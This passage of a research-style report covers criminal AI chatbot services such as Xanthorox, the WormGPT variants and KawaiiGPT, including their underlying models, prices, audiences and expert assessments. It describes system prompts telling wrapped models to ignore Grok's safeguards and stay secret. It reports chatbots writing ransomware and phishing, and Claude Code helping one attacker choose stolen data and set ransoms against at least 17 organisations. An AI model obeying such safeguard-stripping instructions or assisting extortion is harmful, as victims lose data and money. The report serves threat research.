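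Simonovich used jailbreaks to make both chatbots reveal which models they ran on. The output from Keanu's version identified its model as xAI's Grok, and the chatbot later printed a system prompt with instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. A few days later the prompt had changed, and the seller had added instructions to keep it secret. Simonovich concluded that this WormGPT was a wrapper around Grok.

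xzin0vich's version had a system prompt instructing it not to answer as the standard Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design. Those details are public, so it could have repeated them from its training data, but the seller had little reason to mention Mixtral in the system prompt unless he was using it. Anyone can download Mixtral, so he may have hosted it himself.

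Neither xAI nor Mistral confirmed the findings. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that the companies did not reply to its questions. The evidence about Xanthorox is better because Google checked its own records.

WormGPT 4 went on sale around 27 September 2025. Its developers are more secretive, and neither confirm nor deny that they use a jailbroken model. When Unit 42 tested the chatbot, it wrote a ransom note and a working script that encrypted PDF files on a Windows computer.

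KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 first identified in July 2025, is free on GitHub and took the team less than five minutes to set up. It wrote a phishing email and simple programs for moving through a network and stealing emails. Its creator claims to have built a custom model, and Unit 42 does not say whether this is true. But one of his progress reports mentions work involving Grok and Claude, so KawaiiGPT may be another wrapper.

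By June 2026 Rapid7 was describing "WormGPT" as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI. It found that the modern versions shared no code with the original.

### Prices and audiences

| Service | Underlying model | Evidence for the model | Price | Reported audience | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | Gemini and other commercial products | Google's investigation | $300 a month, $2,500 a year | Over 600 Telegram followers; at least 13 subscriptions sold | Google disabled the accounts it found; current status unclear |
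| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | The creator's statement | €60–100 a month, €550 a year, about €5,000 for a private installation | Roughly 200 paying customers, by the creator's count | Closed in August 2023 |
| xzin0vich's WormGPT | Mixtral | System prompt and the chatbot's answers | Subscription or one-off payment, amounts unknown | About 7,500 Telegram members | No closure reported |
| keanu's WormGPT | Grok | System prompt and the chatbot's answers | Unknown | Unknown | No closure reported |
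| WormGPT 4 | Unknown | Developers will not say | $50 a month, $175 a year, $220 for life | 571 Telegram subscribers | On sale in late 2025 |
| KawaiiGPT | Supposedly custom | The creator's claim | Free | Over 500 registered users, by the creator's count; 180 Telegram members | Available in 2026 |

One month of Xanthorox cost $300, which would have bought six single months of WormGPT 4. Lifetime access to WormGPT 4 cost $220, and Xanthorox's annual plan cost as much as eleven of those lifetime memberships. However, a lifetime membership is useful only while the seller stays in business, and the original WormGPT lasted about two months after its release.

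Xanthorox also cost more than any monthly subscription that Lin and colleagues recorded in 2023. The most expensive of those was BLACKHATGPT at $199, which the researchers also paid for but never received. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a copycat WormGPT on sale in 2026 for as little as $15 a month.

The prices of xzin0vich's and keanu's versions of WormGPT are uncertain. CyberScoop reports that they cost about €550 a year, and up to €5,000 for a private installation, but Simonovich's own report gives those prices for the original.

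The audience figures count different things. A Telegram "subscriber" is anyone who follows a channel, which is free, so the figure can include researchers, journalists and the curious. KawaiiGPT's registered users had at least signed up, but they paid nothing, and the total comes from the tool's creator. Only the original WormGPT and Xanthorox have published sales figures. Xanthorox had sold about one known subscription for every 46 followers, so the 7,500 members of xzin0vich's channel are a poor guide to how many people paid him.

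### The "killer of WormGPT"

Xanthorox's developer called it the killer of WormGPT and EvilGPT on its website. The original WormGPT had been gone for almost a year by the earliest date given for Xanthorox, so he may have meant one of the copycats, particularly if the unconfirmed story about his failed partnership with such a group is true. But new sellers kept using the WormGPT name, and WormGPT 4 appeared after he made the boast.

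He has a better case on quality. A recent Gemini model would write much better code than GPT-J, and the loader that Sancho and colleagues obtained from Xanthorox worked. Xanthorox also gave its customers access, which some WormGPT buyers never got. But no one has published a side-by-side test of Xanthorox and WormGPT. By the time Xanthorox appeared, its real competition included every other wrapper around a modern commercial model.

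### How common wrappers already were

SlashNext presented Xanthorox as a break with earlier tools, which it correctly said relied on jailbreaks or other people's models. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised criminal AI services. They covered 14 different services, and the team obtained working samples of nine.

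The researchers checked what the nine services ran on by reading source code where they had it and otherwise watching the traffic between the service and its users. Four used OpenAI models, including Evil-GPT, the other product that Xanthorox had supposedly killed. Two more relied on jailbreak prompts. The evidence on the remaining three was inconclusive, but traffic from one of them, EscapeGPT, contained the names of an OpenAI model and a jailbreak. Wrappers were therefore the usual way to build such a service at least a year before Xanthorox.

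Two of these early tools, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, also wrote malicious code that compiled and that VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, did not detect. Nobody has reported testing Xanthorox's code this way.

Since then, downloadable models have become a serious alternative to both wrappers and subscriptions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face without effective safeguards. Of these, 25 had more than a million downloads each. Download counts are a poor measure of criminal demand, since the most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose one that its makers released without safeguards.

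The team found more telling evidence on three underground forums, including 32 listings related to such models. Experienced users there were giving newcomers scripts and detailed instructions for building their own replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. The role-play lends some support to Trend Micro's suspicion that Xanthorox's flirtatious character could attract customers with no interest in crime.

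### How dangerous did experts think it was?

Scientific American gathered several opinions in the spring of 2025, before Trend Micro published its test or Google published its findings. Daniel Kelley of SlashNext believed Xanthorox was more effective than WormGPT and FraudGPT because it integrated modern chatbot features. He had tested WormGPT in 2023 by asking it for a fraudulent business email, and found the result "remarkably persuasive", but he based his view of Xanthorox only on the developer's videos. He was probably right about the quality of its code, though not about every modern feature, since web search did not work.

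Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd admired Xanthorox's apparent design and thought the tool could become "quite a powerful platform" if development continued. He told SiliconANGLE that locally trained models would let the developers avoid the contest between attackers and the teams who build safeguards. Google later acted against the developer's accounts, which showed that Xanthorox had not avoided that contest.

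Yael Kishon of KELA had seen no talk of Xanthorox on other criminal forums and did not consider it a game changer, though she expected criminal AI tools in general to increase the threat. Her judgement has held up best, partly because she based it on something she could observe.

Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos said that criminal AI in general mostly "broadens the head of the arrow" without sharpening the tip, meaning that criminals can launch known kinds of attack in much greater numbers and in better language. A scammer who once gave himself away by writing to someone in Portugal in Brazilian Portuguese can now get the dialect right. Scientific American also described more sophisticated attacks, such as the deepfake video conference that led an employee of the engineering group Arup to transfer $25 million, but the criminals did not need a chatbot like Xanthorox for that.

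Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, another security company, told the magazine that such tools let people commit cybercrime without being professionals. Unit 42 agrees, and its test of WormGPT 4 offers some support. A beginner could have made the test's request for a script to encrypt files, but would still have needed a way into someone else's computer.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined discussions of AI on cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT to July 2026, in a sample that grew to 175,290 threads. Forum users were fascinated by criminal chatbots and often asked for free access, but the study found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully to learn or to write working tools. Discussion of these products had declined since early 2024. Experienced programmers got more out of AI than newcomers, who often preferred ready-made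 scripts.

The researchers also quote a closing statement from people who said they had developed a well-known criminal chatbot based on GPT-J. In it, the self-described developers called their product nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT and complained that the media never reported this. The researchers do not name the tool, but it sounds very much like WormGPT.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, similarly only partly supports the idea that AI has lowered the barriers to crime. Mentions of AI were concentrated in the preparatory stages of fraud, and only 8 of more than 1,000 concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the money.

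Hughes and colleagues read forums that anyone can join. They acknowledge that criminals may have moved to Telegram and Discord, where Xanthorox's developer did much of his business, so their research could have missed activity there. But they argue that a really useful tool would still have led to guides, add-ons and resellers on the forums, and they found almost none.

### Criminal services and mainstream models

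The best evidence that people pay for criminal AI comes from *Weaponized AI*, a January 2026 report by the cybersecurity company Group-IB. It counts at least three active vendors of self-hosted criminal chatbots, with subscriptions from $30 to $200 a month, and says their customers "likely" number more than 1,000. Group-IB's press release drops the "likely", and the report does not explain how the company arrived at the estimate.

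Group-IB's price list also includes "Xantrox" among the self-hosted chatbots, at $50 to $200 a month. If this is Xanthorox, both the hosting and the price are wrong. Nytheon AI is a stronger example of a self-hosted chatbot, because its sellers name models that a private operator could run. They say it combines several downloadable models, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama, on their own hidden servers. Group-IB confirmed that the chatbot worked and had no ethical restrictions, but does not say that it verified the hosting.

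The company's headline figure is a 371 per cent rise since 2019 in new dark-web posts with AI terms in the title, but nearly all the growth came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The annual total has stayed between about 23,600 and 26,100 since then.

Most criminals who want AI seem to use mainstream products. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, found that more than 77 per cent of some 7,400 underground posts about AI concerned ways around the restrictions in public models. Hughes and colleagues saw widespread adoption of Claude on the forums from January 2026, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, such as fixing a website, which requires neither a jailbreak nor a $300 subscription.

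Investigators have also traced far more harm to mainstream models than to Xanthorox. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. According to the report, as quoted in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (Schneier, 2025), Claude helped the attacker find targets, collect passwords and break into networks. It also chose which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, which sometimes exceeded $500,000.

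At the prices Group-IB reported, 1,000 customers would spend between $30,000 and $200,000 a month on criminal chatbots. One person using Claude Code demanded a ransom from a single victim that was larger than what all the vendors combined would earn in two months. A ransom demand may go unpaid, though, and a seller's revenue doesn't measure the damage its tool does.

A reader of Schneier's blog objected that AI companies have an interest in making their products look powerful, and that Anthropic was vague about what Claude had done. These are fair reasons to doubt some of the details, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic was admitting that its safeguards had failed.

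In 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to use a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed) that it believed was developed with help from AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first, according to *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The announcement does not name the model, so it is unclear which kind of AI service the attacker used.

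The public record probably exaggerates the gap, because AI companies can search their own records for abuse but nobody can search an anonymous seller's. The two categories also overlap, since every request Xanthorox sent to Gemini was itself misuse of a mainstream model.

Safeguards have made that misuse harder. Hughes and colleagues found that since late 2024 most jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots had stopped working within days or a week. ReliaQuest reports that many criminals are turning to downloadable models, which are weaker but more predictable. Others want accounts in programmes that give vetted security professionals freer use of AI companies' best models. One seller advertised such accounts at $140, then cited high demand and raised the price in stages to $600, the cost of two months of Xanthorox. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real.
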